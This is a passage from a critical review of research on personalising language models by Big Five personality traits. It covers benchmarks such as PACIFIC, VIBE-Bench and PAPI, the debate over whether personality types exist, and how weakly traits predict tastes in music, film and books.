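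Trait matching also helped on PrefEval, but less than on PACIFIC. A mixed history raised the PrefEval score from 46 to 67.5 per cent, and matching the trait raised it further to 82.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe the first rise as slight, although it is the larger of the two. On PACIFIC, Gemma gained 3.5 points from a mixed history and another 34 from matching. Adding trait labels to the preferences raised Gemma's accuracy on PACIFIC by 13 points but had no effect on PrefEval. Traits seem to organise preferences much better when the preferences were written from traits.

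The 15-point gain on PrefEval from matching may show that personality links a person's tastes, or only that preferences with the same label resemble one another. Five preferences labelled as low extraversion probably all mention crowds, noise or time alone, and a model can apply that theme to a new question without any notion of personality. PrefEval also can't show that such preferences occur together in one person, because it consists of separate preferences, and Zhao and colleagues assembled each five-item history by picking ones with the same label.

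### Retrieval without labels

A deployed assistant has no trait labels, so Zhao and colleagues built a retriever to find useful preferences in an unlabelled collection. One network turns the question into a vector, another does the same for each preference, and the retriever picks the preferences whose vectors are closest to the question's. A standard retriever, which matches by meaning, gave an accuracy of 30.25 per cent on PACIFIC. Training this retriever further to match questions with preferences that share a trait raised accuracy to 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for Gemma with five preferences of the right trait. On PrefEval, the same training raised accuracy from 74.6 to 80.8 per cent.

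It is unclear what this retriever has learned. A question about festival tickets may suggest that extraversion is relevant, but it doesn't show whether the person asking is outgoing. That wouldn't matter in a real person's history, where the relevant preferences would mostly reflect the same level of extraversion. But if the collection contains preferences from both outgoing and reserved users, the retriever can find the right ones only by using hints in Gemini's wording of the question. PACIFIC's questions contain such hints because Gemini wrote each one with a trait in mind, but real users' questions may not.

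### Models' trouble with low-trait users

When Gemma had only labels and scores, it answered every question correctly for users high in openness and 97.5 per cent for users high in extraversion, but none for users low in extraversion or agreeableness. Zhao and colleagues also asked it to name a user's trait from their preferences, and it recognised all of the high traits but only 0 to 40 per cent of the low ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 54.5 to about 86 per cent when it judged the text of an answer instead of a user.

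Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias. Training on human feedback makes models pleasant, so a model may be less likely to describe a user as disorganised or disagreeable, even though a low score on a trait is not a fault. They warn that such a model would recommend what sounds admirable rather than what the user wants.

The evidence for that warning is weaker than it looks. When Gemma worked directly from users' preferences, it scored about 75 per cent for low-trait users and 52 per cent for high-trait ones. When Llama was given labels and scores, it did as badly on high traits as on low ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini used the labels correctly for both high and low traits, never scoring below 85 per cent. The main problem therefore seems to be that small models handle trait labels badly.

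GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, showed one sign of the bias. Without any history, it chose the right answer for 55 per cent of agreeable users and only 12.5 per cent of disagreeable ones, so it favours the kind option by default. With five preferences as history, its accuracy for disagreeable users rose to 95 per cent, so the bias is likely to harm mainly new users with unpopular tastes.

### VIBE-Bench: a fixed table from traits to advice

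The histories in PACIFIC consist of preferences, so they resemble the answers. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed *VIBE-BENCH* to avoid this resemblance. (This is a different Jiang from the one who worked on the MPI.) Its users chat about work and hobbies, and the model must infer from these chats how each user would like to cope with an upsetting event. A personality-based user model would be most valuable in this situation, where a system knows something about a person but nothing relevant to the request.

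The dataset has 3,504 personas, four for each of 876 occupations, and 12,239 conversations. Jiang and colleagues built each persona's history and request in four steps:

1. **Choose the traits.** Each persona is high on one Big Five trait and low on one or two others. Jiang and colleagues took 348 statements from the IPIP-NEO-300 and another Big Five questionnaire, and wrote an opposite for each, such as "Sometimes tell lies" for "Tell the truth".
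2. **Write the events.** GPT-5 works several of these statements into an incident at the persona's job.
3. **Write the conversations.** GPT-5-mini turns the incidents, along with others about hobbies, into chats that reveal the trait without naming it. Each persona has two to four chats.
4. **Write the request and the right answer.** GPT-5-mini describes a distressing event, picks a coping strategy from those that a table allows for the persona's high trait, and writes a supportive reply based on it.

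The table determines what each persona counts as wanting:

| High trait | Allowed strategies, with number of personas |
|---|---|
| Openness | reappraisal (485), acceptance (199) |
| Conscientiousness | problem solving (299), social support (255), mindfulness (140) |
| Extraversion | social support (306), problem solving (234), reappraisal (172) |
| Agreeableness | social support (322), distraction (282), acceptance (97) |
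| Neuroticism | suppression (397), avoidance (316) |

Reappraisal means thinking about the situation differently, and suppression means deliberately pushing unwanted thoughts out of mind. Jiang and colleagues justify the table with a meta-analysis that found correlations between the traits and people's coping strategies. But these correlations describe what people tend to do, which may differ from the help they want. Someone who habitually avoids problems might turn to an assistant because avoidance isn't working. PACIFIC's rule for neuroticism gives anxious users reassurance, while this table gives them the coping strategies they already tend to use. Both datasets treat their rule as the user's preference, though no users were asked whether it was.

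Jiang and colleagues tested several ways of giving a model the history. Each figure is an average over six models on 128 test personas:

| Method | Right strategy (%) |
|---|---:|
| No history | 21.5 |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 21.5 |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 22.7 |
| Summary of the user in the prompt | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the training personas | 18.0 |

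None of these methods works. Always recommending social support would be right for 25 per cent of personas in the full dataset. The differences between methods are small for a test of this size. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the wording of the reference replies, but the models used the wrong strategies.

Jiang and colleagues trained models to name the dominant trait from the chats, and these were over 96 per cent accurate, so the difficulty isn't in recognising personality. When they told fine-tuned models the trait, accuracy on strategies still rose only to 21 or 22 per cent. When they also removed the step of choosing a strategy to suit the event, accuracy reached 57 and 68 per cent in two models.

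Some of this step may be impossible to learn. Each trait allows two or three strategies, and GPT-5-mini chose among them for each event. Always picking the most common strategy for a persona's true trait would be right only 52 per cent of the time. To do better, a model has to predict GPT-5-mini's choice for each event.

Models can learn the table's links between traits and strategies when the training data states them explicitly. Accuracy rose by about 44 points when Jiang and colleagues trained models on written reasoning that named the trait and then the strategy. They also asked GPT-5-mini, which had written the replies, to infer the links from the replies and the users' data, and its answers differed markedly from the table. A low score on VIBE-Bench may therefore show only that a model links traits to strategies differently from the benchmark's designers.

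A second task in VIBE-Bench, which doesn't involve the Big Five, asks whether a user's hobbies match the interests typical of their occupation. Fine-tuned models got 84 per cent right, compared with 62 per cent for the best prompting method. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the histories between users, the accuracy of two fine-tuned models fell to about 50 per cent, so these models had been relying on the histories rather than on quirks in the generated text.

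### PAPI: real answers to real questionnaires

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPI (Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories), a dataset that treats real people's questionnaire answers as their preferences. A model learns from a person's 120 answers on the IPIP-NEO-120, then predicts their answers on the IPIP-NEO-300.

The data cover 307,313 people, the same number as in Johnson's released file for the 300-item form. Zhu and colleagues write that each person completed both questionnaires, but the 120 answers were probably taken from the same 300. If so, each person gave the training and test answers in one sitting. This makes prediction easier than it would be for an assistant serving people on another day, when some of their answers would have changed.

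The score is the average distance between the model's answer and the person's on the five-point scale. If someone rates "Trust others" as very accurate (5) and the model answers moderately inaccurate (2), the distance is 3. Zhu and colleagues average these distances within each trait and then over people, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 4 (worst).

They also propose a method called Personality Activation Search (PAS), which changes a model's internal activity while it answers and leaves its weights alone. It works on attention heads, small components that pass information between words:

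1. **Record activity.** The program turns the person's questionnaire statements into short texts in which the answer to "Do you agree?" is yes or no, and records how each attention head responds.
2. **Find useful heads.** For each head, it trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. It keeps the heads whose classifiers do best on texts held back from training.
3. **Push the activity.** Each classifier defines a direction, *σ*, that separates agreement from disagreement. When the model answers new questions, the program adds *ασ* to the head's output.
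4. **Set the strength.** It searches for the value of *α* between 0 and 10 that gives the smallest distance from the person's answers.

The result takes up about 1,000 numbers per person, so a company could store one for every user. Zhu and colleagues compared PAS with several alternatives. The table shows the average distance over the Big Five, so lower is better:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
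|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAS | 0.88 | 0.95 | – |
| Merging models trained for high and low traits | 1.00 | 1.04 | – |
| The 120 answers in the prompt | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| A written personality description in the prompt | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.49 | 1.44 | – |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 1.52 | 1.51 | – |

PAS clearly improves the small model, Llama-3-8B, and brings it level with GPT-4o, although Zhu and colleagues say that it outperforms GPT-4o. On a separate questionnaire about manipulative, self-absorbed and callous tendencies, GPT-4o was much closer to people's answers, with an average distance of 0.80 against 1.49 for Llama-3-8B with PAS. The scores exclude the questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, which were about a fifth of the total.

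Several of the alternatives are weak baselines. If a person used all five answers equally often, always choosing "neither accurate nor inaccurate" would give an average error of 1.2, which is lower than the error of DPO or PPO. The DPO training used pairs of opposite answers and left out neutral ones, so it could teach a model little about how strongly a person agrees.

A simple statistical method would have been a better comparison. Johnson's average alpha of 0.75 for four-item facets implies that answers within a facet correlate at about 0.43. Predictions based on four known answers would then correlate at about 0.57 with a new answer from the same facet. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the average error would be roughly 0.7, which is lower than that of PAS or GPT-4o. The true error is probably somewhat higher, because Johnson built the short form by dropping the items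 that fitted their facets least well. Even so, a language model may do no better than a simple statistical method on this task.

GPT-4o did surprisingly badly with written descriptions. It was off by 0.88 when it saw the 120 answers and by 1.54 when it saw a prose summary of them written by Llama-3-70B. In the example Zhu and colleagues print, the summary describes the person as a social butterfly and a natural leader based on answers such as "moderately accurate". Such a summary loses the difference between slight and strong agreement, and a model playing the described character probably exaggerates further. A similar loss is likely when researchers define simulated users by a paragraph of personality description.

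### Which questions and which people PAPI tests

The 300-item questionnaire includes the 120 items of the short one, as Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) noted in the first version of the paper. If the test used all 300, the model would already have seen 40 per cent of the answers. Zhu and colleagues say they excluded the 120 items from a separate test in which models wrote longer texts, but they don't say whether they did so for the main score. The project's code repository, under the name zhu-minjun, lists a file that splits the 300 items for the test set, which suggests that they separated the 120 items from the rest.

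The scores also suggest that the test excluded the 120 items whose answers were in GPT-4o's prompt. If the test had included them and GPT-4o had copied the answers correctly, its average error of 0.88 would imply an error of 1.47 on the remaining 180 items, about as bad as DPO on the small model. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4o did well on other questionnaire items. Overlap therefore probably doesn't explain the results, though only checking the file could settle this.

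Zhu and colleagues sorted everyone into 300 clusters of similar answers and tested the person closest to the centre of each. This covers a wide range of profiles with few people, but each centre is an average of about 1,000 people, which smooths out individual quirks. The person closest to it is likely to have more typical answers than most of the cluster. Someone who loves parties but hates talking to strangers would rarely be chosen. People with such unusual combinations of answers are the hardest to predict from a general pattern, so the published errors are probably lower than they would be for a random sample. The sample also gives small clusters as much weight as large ones, so its average doesn't describe the population.

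### The circularity objection

PACIFIC and VIBE-Bench derive both the user's history and the correct answer from a trait. A model succeeds by recognising the trait and selecting the answer the designers associate with it. Its success doesn't show that people with the trait would choose that answer.

A benchmark built from model-written preferences can't show that the traits behind them are valid, because the same method would work with star signs. Researchers could ask a language model to write preferences for Leos, who supposedly love attention, and Virgos, who supposedly love order, then keep only the items that a second model considered typical of the sign. If a third model saw five Leo preferences and had to pick a birthday party for the user, it would choose one that put the user on stage. It would do better when the preferences all came from one sign than when they were mixed, and better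 still when it was told the sign, even if astrology were false. The Big Five have far more scientific support than star signs, but that support has to come from studies of people, since the benchmark would look the same without it.

Zhao and colleagues checked their answer key with 15 annotators, including doctoral students, engineers and data analysts, who first took a Big Five test based on IPIP items. Each annotator then received 25 items that matched their own dominant trait and picked the answer that best fitted the stated preference. Their choices matched the key 78 per cent of the time, and agreement between annotators was high (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Annotators also said they personally preferred the keyed answer to the other three 91 per cent of the time.

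The first of these results concerns reading comprehension, because an introvert can see as well as anyone that a pit pass suits a user who loves the pit. It also raises doubt about the answer key, because if people agree closely with one another but disagree with the key on a fifth of the choices, they must often be agreeing on a different answer.

The 91 per cent figure is more relevant because it concerns the annotators' own preferences. But Zhao and colleagues gave each item only to people with the matching trait, so the figure can't show whether the trait explains the preference. Annotators low in extraversion might also have preferred the extravert's answer. Oddly, annotators preferred the keyed answer more often than they could identify it, which suggests that they knew which answer was keyed when they approved it. A better check would be to give the same questions to people at both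 ends of a trait, hide the preference and the key, and count how often their choices differ as predicted.

Jiang and colleagues defend VIBE-Bench more modestly, as a controlled test of reasoning, and acknowledge that their checks establish how well it was built more than how realistic it is. They call the links between traits and strategies weak priors for users about whom a system knows nothing relevant, and say that a user's stated preferences should always override them. VIBE-Bench works as a test case for algorithms whether or not those links are real.

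GRAVITY, a framework for generating synthetic preference data, combines Big Five traits with values and culture. A richer profile may describe a person better, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because someone still has to decide what a person with that profile would prefer. It also makes it harder to tell how much the traits contribute, unless researchers compare the full profile with one that omits the traits.

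This objection does not apply to PAPI because real people supplied both the training and test answers. However, it predicts how people describe themselves, not which of two replies they would choose. Zhu and colleagues also assume that a good assistant for a person would answer the questionnaire as that person does, which amounts to assuming that people want an assistant like themselves.

They tested this assumption in one small experiment, the only one in these three projects in which people judged ordinary assistant replies. Three graduate students filled in the IPIP-NEO-120. Zhu and colleagues used PAS to shift Llama-3-70B towards each student's answers, and made a second version from the same answers reversed. The students compared replies to 300 general prompts with those of the unmodified model, without knowing which was which:

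| Version | Preferred to original | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched to the student | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Matched to reversed answers | 29% | 33% | 38% |

The matched version did somewhat better than the original and the reversed one somewhat worse. With only three students, this is weak evidence about users in general. A simpler explanation for the gap between the matched and reversed versions is that almost anyone would like the reversed one less. Most people describe themselves as fairly kind, reliable and calm, so reversing their answers produces an assistant that is unkind, careless and anxious. Giving each student a version matched to another student would have separated a preference for one's own personality from a preference for a pleasant one.

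## Whether people fall into personality types

A developer who sorts users into preference classes assumes that people fall into groups whose members want roughly the same things. Big Five profiles would be a natural basis for such classes if many people had scores close to one of a few typical profiles and few people had scores in between. Psychologists have used clustering programs to look for such groups, and the results depend heavily on how the programs work.

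### How a program finds clusters

The simplest common clustering method is k-means. Each person is a point in a space with one axis per trait, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters. The program places that many centres at random, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes cluster. The program always produces the requested number of clusters, whether or not there are gaps between groups of people in the data.

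Suppose a researcher uses a clustering program to find two clusters on a single trait that follows a smooth bell curve. The program cuts the curve at the average and reports a "low" type 0.80 standard deviations below it and a "high" type 0.80 above. Every other large sample with the same distribution will give the same two centres, so replication is weak evidence for types.

A Gaussian mixture model is more flexible. It describes the distribution of people as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

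$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, N(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Cloud *k* has a centre μ, a shape Σ and a share *w* of the population. Programs usually fit the clouds by expectation–maximisation, the alternating procedure that EM-DPO also uses. Each person gets a probability of belonging to each cloud. A cloud can stretch in any direction, so one cloud can fit an elongated group that k-means might split into several clusters.

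Researchers often choose the number of clouds with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of people and *L* the probability of the data under the model. The model with the lowest value is preferred. With five traits, an extra cloud adds 21 parameters: five for its centre, 15 for its shape and one for its share. In a sample of 145,388 people, these add a penalty of about 250. The extra cloud offsets this penalty if it makes the average person's scores about 0.09 per cent more probable. Questionnaire scores never follow a perfect bell curve, so in samples this large several clouds will have a lower BIC than one, even if there are no groups.

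### Four clusters in 1.5 million people

In 2018 Martin Gerlach and three colleagues at Northwestern University reported finding at least four personality types in the answers of more than 1.5 million people. Their first attempt had produced 16. According to Northwestern University's *Personality types are real after all* (2018), William Revelle, the team's personality psychologist, considered 16 types ridiculous given the existing literature. He had believed there were none, and he challenged his colleagues to refine the analysis.

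The code they released, Amaral Lab's *Personality Types*, sets out the procedure for one of the four data sets, which comes from Johnson's 300-item files:

1. **Locate people.** Factor analysis turns the answers of 145,388 people into positions on the five traits.
2. **Fit clouds.** The program fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clouds and picks a number by the BIC.
3. **Measure crowding.** For each cloud, it estimates how densely people are packed around the centre.
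4. **Compare with chance.** It makes the same estimate in randomised data, where each trait keeps its distribution but the traits no longer have anything to do with one another. A cluster counts as meaningful if its centre is significantly more crowded in the real data.

As Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, recount, the usual criteria suggested 13 clusters, and only four survived the comparison with randomised data. The table gives the traits on which each differs most from the average person, in standard deviations:

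| Cluster | Average scores of its members |
|---|---|
| Average | within 0.60 of the mean on every trait |
| Role model | conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52, neuroticism −0.70 |
| Reserved | openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centred | extraversion +0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

Gerlach told Inverse, in *What's Your Personality Type?*, that the strongest argument for the types was that they appeared in four data sets, which different researchers had collected with different questions. This slightly overstates the evidence, since two of the four clusters appeared in only three of the data sets. Also, a pattern that appears in all four data sets need not be a set of groups.

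The comparison with randomised data tests whether the traits combine independently, and psychologists already knew that they don't. If two traits have a correlation of 0.3 and their joint distribution has a single smooth peak, about 17 per cent more people will score close to 0.7 standard deviations above average on both than in randomised data. That difference is easy to detect with 145,388 people. Ones and Wiernik make a similar objection. They accept that some combinations of traits are more common than others, but point out that the four clusters overlap heavily and that all their centres lie within one standard deviation of the average on every trait. They prefer Revelle's phrase, "lumps in the batter".

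### Whether skewed scores explain the clusters

In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, a commentary that takes its title from the Northwestern paper, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) showed that the method can find clusters where none exist. They generated artificial scores on two traits from a single lopsided distribution. The best-fitting mixture had seven components, because a mixture can only imitate a lopsided shape by adding more components. Three of the seven passed the Northwestern test for meaningful clusters.

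Questionnaire scores can easily be skewed. A rating scale stops at 5, so people who would have gone higher all choose 5. The Northwestern team's scores were skewed, and the traits they measured were not fully independent.

This account also fits a reanalysis of the 300-item data in which Freudenstein and colleagues (2019) could place only 42 per cent of respondents in any of the four clusters. In the artificial data, 45.5 per cent of the points belonged to one of the three false clusters. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the simulation had two traits instead of five and Katahira and colleagues didn't fit it to the real scores. They also say they didn't measure how much skewness affected the original results.

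In *Reply to Katahira et al. “Distribution of personality”*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) answered an earlier version of the commentary. They agreed that skewness can produce false clusters, then tried to show that it couldn't account for theirs. They labelled everyone high or low on each trait, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and counted the people in each. For comparison, they generated artificial people by drawing each trait separately from the same skewed distributions. Skewness alone made some combinations much more common than others. Each of their clusters except the average one matched a combination. These three combinations were among the five with the most people, and held far more people than expected from skewness alone.

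I don't think this reply settles much, because the artificial people's traits were independent.

In the published version of their commentary, Katahira and colleagues write that false clusters appear only when the scores are skewed and there is some dependence between the traits. The comparison in the reply includes only the skew.

Correlations between traits can make some combinations more common even if people don't fall into distinct groups. If all five traits had correlations of 0.2 with one another (counting calmness instead of neuroticism), 7.7 per cent of people would be on the desirable side of all five, and another 7.7 per cent on the undesirable side. Each figure would be 3.1 per cent if the traits were independent. Replication Index's *32 Personality Types* (2019), a psychologist's blog post, reports this pattern in a large internet survey, where all 32 combinations occurred and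 these two were the most common. The post attributes much of the excess to some people rating themselves too favourably on every trait.

Gerlach and colleagues also say they did not claim that everyone belongs to a type. They describe regions in a space of continuous traits where people are more concentrated. An algorithm that assigns every user to a preference class therefore assumes more than Gerlach and colleagues claimed in the best-known recent study of types.

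### Resilient, overcontrolled and undercontrolled people

An older line of research found three personality types, which *Resilient, overcontrolled, and undercontrolled boys* (1996) identified in 300 adolescents. Resilient people are low in neuroticism and above average on the other four traits. Overcontrolled people are anxious and inhibited, while undercontrolled people are impulsive and tend to be low in conscientiousness and agreeableness.

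Raters sorted statements by how well they described each boy. Researchers then ran a factor analysis on people instead of items, so each factor was a typical profile. Replication Index objects that a profile is not a type. Some boys resembled the first profile, others were its opposite, and every boy had some degree of resemblance to all three profiles. Splitting the boys by whether they resembled each of the three would give eight types.

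Later studies mostly ran cluster analyses on Big Five scores. Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021), in *Personality types revisited*, reviewed 19 of them and counted how often each type appeared:

| Type | Studies, out of 19 |
|---|---:|
| Resilient | 19 |
| Undercontrolled | 17 |
| Overcontrolled | 16 |
| Reserved | 6 |
| Confident | 4 |
| Low on all desirable traits | 2 |

Data without distinct personality types would produce much the same results as those in the first three rows. The Big Five correlate in similar ways almost everywhere, so people vary most along a line from calm, outgoing and reliable to anxious, withdrawn and careless. A clustering program that has to divide people along this line puts those at the calm, outgoing and reliable end in a "resilient" cluster. When a researcher asks for three clusters, simulated people with realistic trait correlations but no built-in groups fall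 into roughly the same three types.

The number of types is much less stable. One earlier study found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. Kerber and colleagues applied three clustering methods to data from 22,820 people in the same German household survey and settled on five. Their review had led them to expect a confident type as the fifth, but they found a "vulnerable-resilient" type instead.

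The number of types also depends partly on researchers' judgement. In *Identifying HEXACO personality types*, Veríssimo, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) considered dividing 1,398 students in Porto into three to six clusters. They rejected six as less stable and harder to interpret, and chose five partly because the groups made sense. Each of the five held between 17.7 and 22.1 per cent of the students. Clusters this even in size could be natural groups, but dividing a continuous distribution could also produce them.

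### Testing categories against dimensions

Distinct groups can exist without a visible gap between their scores. The combined scores of two equally large groups with the same spread form a single hump unless the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Psychologists therefore developed taxometric methods to detect subtler signs of a boundary.

One such method uses three measurements that differ between the suspected groups, such as grip strength, height and depth of voice in a mixed crowd of men and women. The researcher orders people by grip strength and checks how closely height and depth of voice are related within each stretch of the order. The relationship is weak at both ends, because nearly everyone with a weak grip is a woman and nearly everyone with a strong grip is a man. It peaks in the middle, where the two groups overlap and tall people tend to have deep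 voices because they tend to be men. If people differed only by degree along one dimension, there would be no such peak.

Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Most now simulate data with two groups and data with a single dimension, both matched to the real measurements, and calculate which simulated curve the real one resembles more. The index runs from 0 to 1. Values below 0.45 favour a dimension, values above 0.55 favour categories, and values in between are ambiguous. In tests on artificial data, averaging the index over several procedures gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

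Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, in *Dimensions over categories* (2020), collected 317 findings made with this index. About 76 per cent favoured a dimension, 17 per cent favoured categories and the rest were ambiguous. Normal personality was among the areas with consistent support for dimensions. Of the findings made without the index, 58 per cent favoured categories, so the older practice of judging by eye seems to have been badly biased towards categories.

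The method can detect categories when they exist. It identified biological sex as one and, more tentatively, autism and problem gambling. Haslam and colleagues conclude that categories are "perhaps mythical in the field of personality".

Taxometric studies usually examine one characteristic at a time, so they bear more directly on whether extraverts are a distinct kind of person than on whether people with certain combinations of the five traits form a group. They also don't show whether preferences form groups. For example, people who use screen readers may well want plain text instead of tables, but nobody would expect their Big Five scores to set them apart from other people.

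### Myers–Briggs, Keirsey and the retest problem

The best-known personality types come from dividing scores at a cutoff, not from looking for clusters of similar people. The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator places people on one side or the other of four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Each side has a letter, and the four-letter combinations give 16 types. David Keirsey grouped these into four temperaments, each defined by two of the letters, and researchers have since used his scheme to label users of language models.

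Cutting a score makes the result unstable for people near the cut. If scores on two occasions follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the chance that a person lands on opposite sides of the median is

$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

With a retest correlation of 0.90, about what the German manual reports for the NEO PI-R traits after a month, 14 per cent of people switch sides on a given scale. Across four independent scales, 46 per cent change at least one letter, and 60 per cent do if the correlation is 0.80. A Keirsey temperament depends on only two letters, so fewer people change temperament, 27 per cent at a correlation of 0.90 and 37 per cent at 0.80.

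Dividing the Big Five into types in the same way works no better. Scoring each trait as high or low gives 32 profiles, and with a retest correlation of 0.90, 54 per cent of people would have a different profile a month later. A system that stored the profile would treat them as different people, even though most of their scores would have barely changed.

Replication Index suggests giving people a letter for a trait only if they score at least one standard deviation from the average. This avoids many arbitrary labels, but about two-thirds of people get no letter for a given trait, and around 15 per cent get no letters.

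### What cutting a score costs

Cutting also weakens predictions. Let *X* be a standardised trait with a bell-shaped distribution, and let *D* be +1 for people above the median and −1 for people below. The correlation between the label and the full score is the average distance from the mean:

$$\text{corr}(X, D) = E|X| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

If a preference rises steadily with the trait, its correlation with the label is 0.80 times its correlation with the score, so a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so it falls from 9 to 5.7 per cent. The label therefore explains 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the variance that the score explains.

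Finer cuts lose much less. The table assumes that the researcher puts the cuts in the best places:

| What the system stores | Explained variance kept | A correlation of 0.30 becomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full score | 100% | 0.30 |
| Five bands | 92% | 0.29 |
| Three bands | 81% | 0.27 |
| High or low | 64% | 0.24 |
| One of three types for all five traits | 21% | about 0.14 |

The last row describes k-means with three clusters on five independent traits. The best split cuts the data into three equal wedges, whose centres lie 1.04 standard deviations from the overall mean. This accounts for 1.07 of the five units of total variance. Real traits correlate, so three types would keep somewhat more of the variance, but still much less than a high or low label on each trait would.

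If the traits are independent and their effects add up, the 32 high/low profiles keep 64 per cent of the variation that the scores explain, as a single split does. But the profiles need more data. Suppose the five scores explain 10 per cent of the variation in some preference, so the profiles explain 6.4 per cent. A formula based on the scores has six numbers to estimate, while a table of profiles has 32 averages. With 1,000 people, each profile has only about 31, and random error in the averages cancels roughly half of the benefit. On new people, the table would explain about 3 per cent of the variation and the formula more than 9.

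### The case for using types anyway

Chidambaram and colleagues defend types as a standard approximation, which doesn't require people to fall into natural groups. A mixture of enough types can approximate almost any distribution of tastes, so economists use mixtures when they don't know the distribution's shape. Katahira and colleagues' simulation relied on the same property. Its seven clouds described well where the points lay, though they were a poor guide to how many groups there were. In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues found the original and imitation data so similar that a statistical test could barely distinguish them.

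Types also make some problems manageable. A developer can't train a separate language model for each of a million users, but can train one for each of four types. Users with little history then benefit from what the system has learned from others of their type. This approach needs less data than a separate model for each person, though a formula that shares a few trait weights across all users can need even less.

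Types can also capture preferences that depend on a combination of traits. For example, an anxious, organised user might want a checklist, while an anxious, disorganised one might want a single next step. A formula that adds separate effects for neuroticism and conscientiousness can't represent such a preference. Labelling each trait high or low keeps about 41 per cent of the variance due to a pure interaction of this kind. Adding a term for the product of the two scores to the formula would keep all of it, but somebody has to think to include that term, and five traits have ten possible pairs.

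Studies comparing personality types with traits as predictors have had mixed results. Kerber and colleagues cite one in which Big Five scores explained more of people's general functioning and depression in old age than types did, and others in which types improved predictions of behaviour, including aggressiveness. They consider the first comparison somewhat unfair, because simplifying scores into types inevitably loses variance. That loss still gives a company reasonable grounds to store its users' scores rather than their types.

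Personality types are also easier to picture than five percentile scores, which helps a designer write a suitable tone of voice for, say, a "reserved" user. If the company lets users switch tones freely, a wrong label does little harm.

The approximation is safest when people can belong partly to several classes. A system could use EM-DPO's class probabilities to blend the classes' models for someone who falls between classes, whereas assigning that person only to the most likely class would lose information. More classes also help, as long as each has enough users to train a model.

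Types mislead when researchers treat the number of classes as a discovery about people, or treat everyone in a class as alike. Labelling people high or low on a trait leaves 36 per cent of its variance within the groups. The simulated P1, P2 and P3 users have none of this variation, so an algorithm that separates them may do worse on real people, many of whom are near a boundary. Types can also distort fairness calculations. A shared model that minimises the largest average regret of any class protects each class's average member, but an unusual person in a large class can lose more than any of those averages. Drawing the boundaries differently would also change which class counts as worst off.

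## How well traits predict what people like and choose

Full Big Five trait scores preserve more information about a person's preferences than types do, but even full scores may not predict those preferences well. To measure how well they do, psychologists, economists and builders of recommender systems have compared people's questionnaire scores with the music they enjoy, the books they read and the gambles they accept.

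### What a correlation means for prediction

Most of these studies report correlations, which are easy to overrate. Suppose two people differ on a trait, and somebody guesses that the one with the higher score also has the stronger taste for jazz. If trait and taste follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, the guess is right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Guess is right | Variance explained | Typical error falls by |
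|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.06 | 52% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 13% |

The last column compares predicting a person's taste from the trait with predicting the average taste for everyone.

Several traits together predict a taste better than one does. Five uncorrelated traits that each correlate at 0.15 with a taste explain 5 × 0.15² of its variance, or about 11 per cent. The combined prediction correlates with the taste at 0.34 and is right about which of two people has the stronger taste 61 per cent of the time. The remaining 89 per cent of the variance comes from both real differences in taste and random error in people's answers.

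### Music, films and books

Rentfrow and Gosling grouped musical preferences into four dimensions in *The do re mi's of everyday life* (2003), using six studies with more than 3,500 people in all. *Listening, Watching, and Reading* (Rentfrow, Goldberg and Zilca, 2011) reports that research on such dimensions found that open people tend to like "reflective and complex" music, such as classical and jazz. Extraverted, agreeable and conscientious people tend to like "upbeat and conventional" music, such as pop and country.

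The link between personality and musical taste is plausible but weak. In *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017) pooled earlier studies of how the Big Five and sensation seeking (a liking for intense new experiences) relate to preferences for five styles of music. Only 6 of the 30 pooled correlations reached 0.1, and the average was 0.058. The largest involved openness, which had small correlations with three styles. According to *Associations Between Musical Preferences and Personality* (2020), the same meta-analysis showed that the correlations were inconsistent, so some of the averages may hide stronger links in particular groups. A developer would need to know which groups those are to make much use of the links.

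Rentfrow and colleagues found stronger links with a broader measure of taste. They asked 3,227 people how much they liked 108 genres of music, film, television and reading material, and factor analysis produced five broad tastes. About 950 of them had also completed a long IPIP questionnaire. Roughly half of this smaller group came from the Oregon volunteers who had helped Goldberg develop the item pool, and the rest had answered online advertisements.

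The table gives figures for the Oregon volunteers first and the online group second. The questionnaire's name for openness is intellect.

| Taste | Typical genres | A leading trait correlation | Variance explained by age, sex and education | With the Big Five added |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Communal | romance, soap operas, pop | agreeableness: 0.41, 0.34 | 31%, 18% | 41%, 30% |
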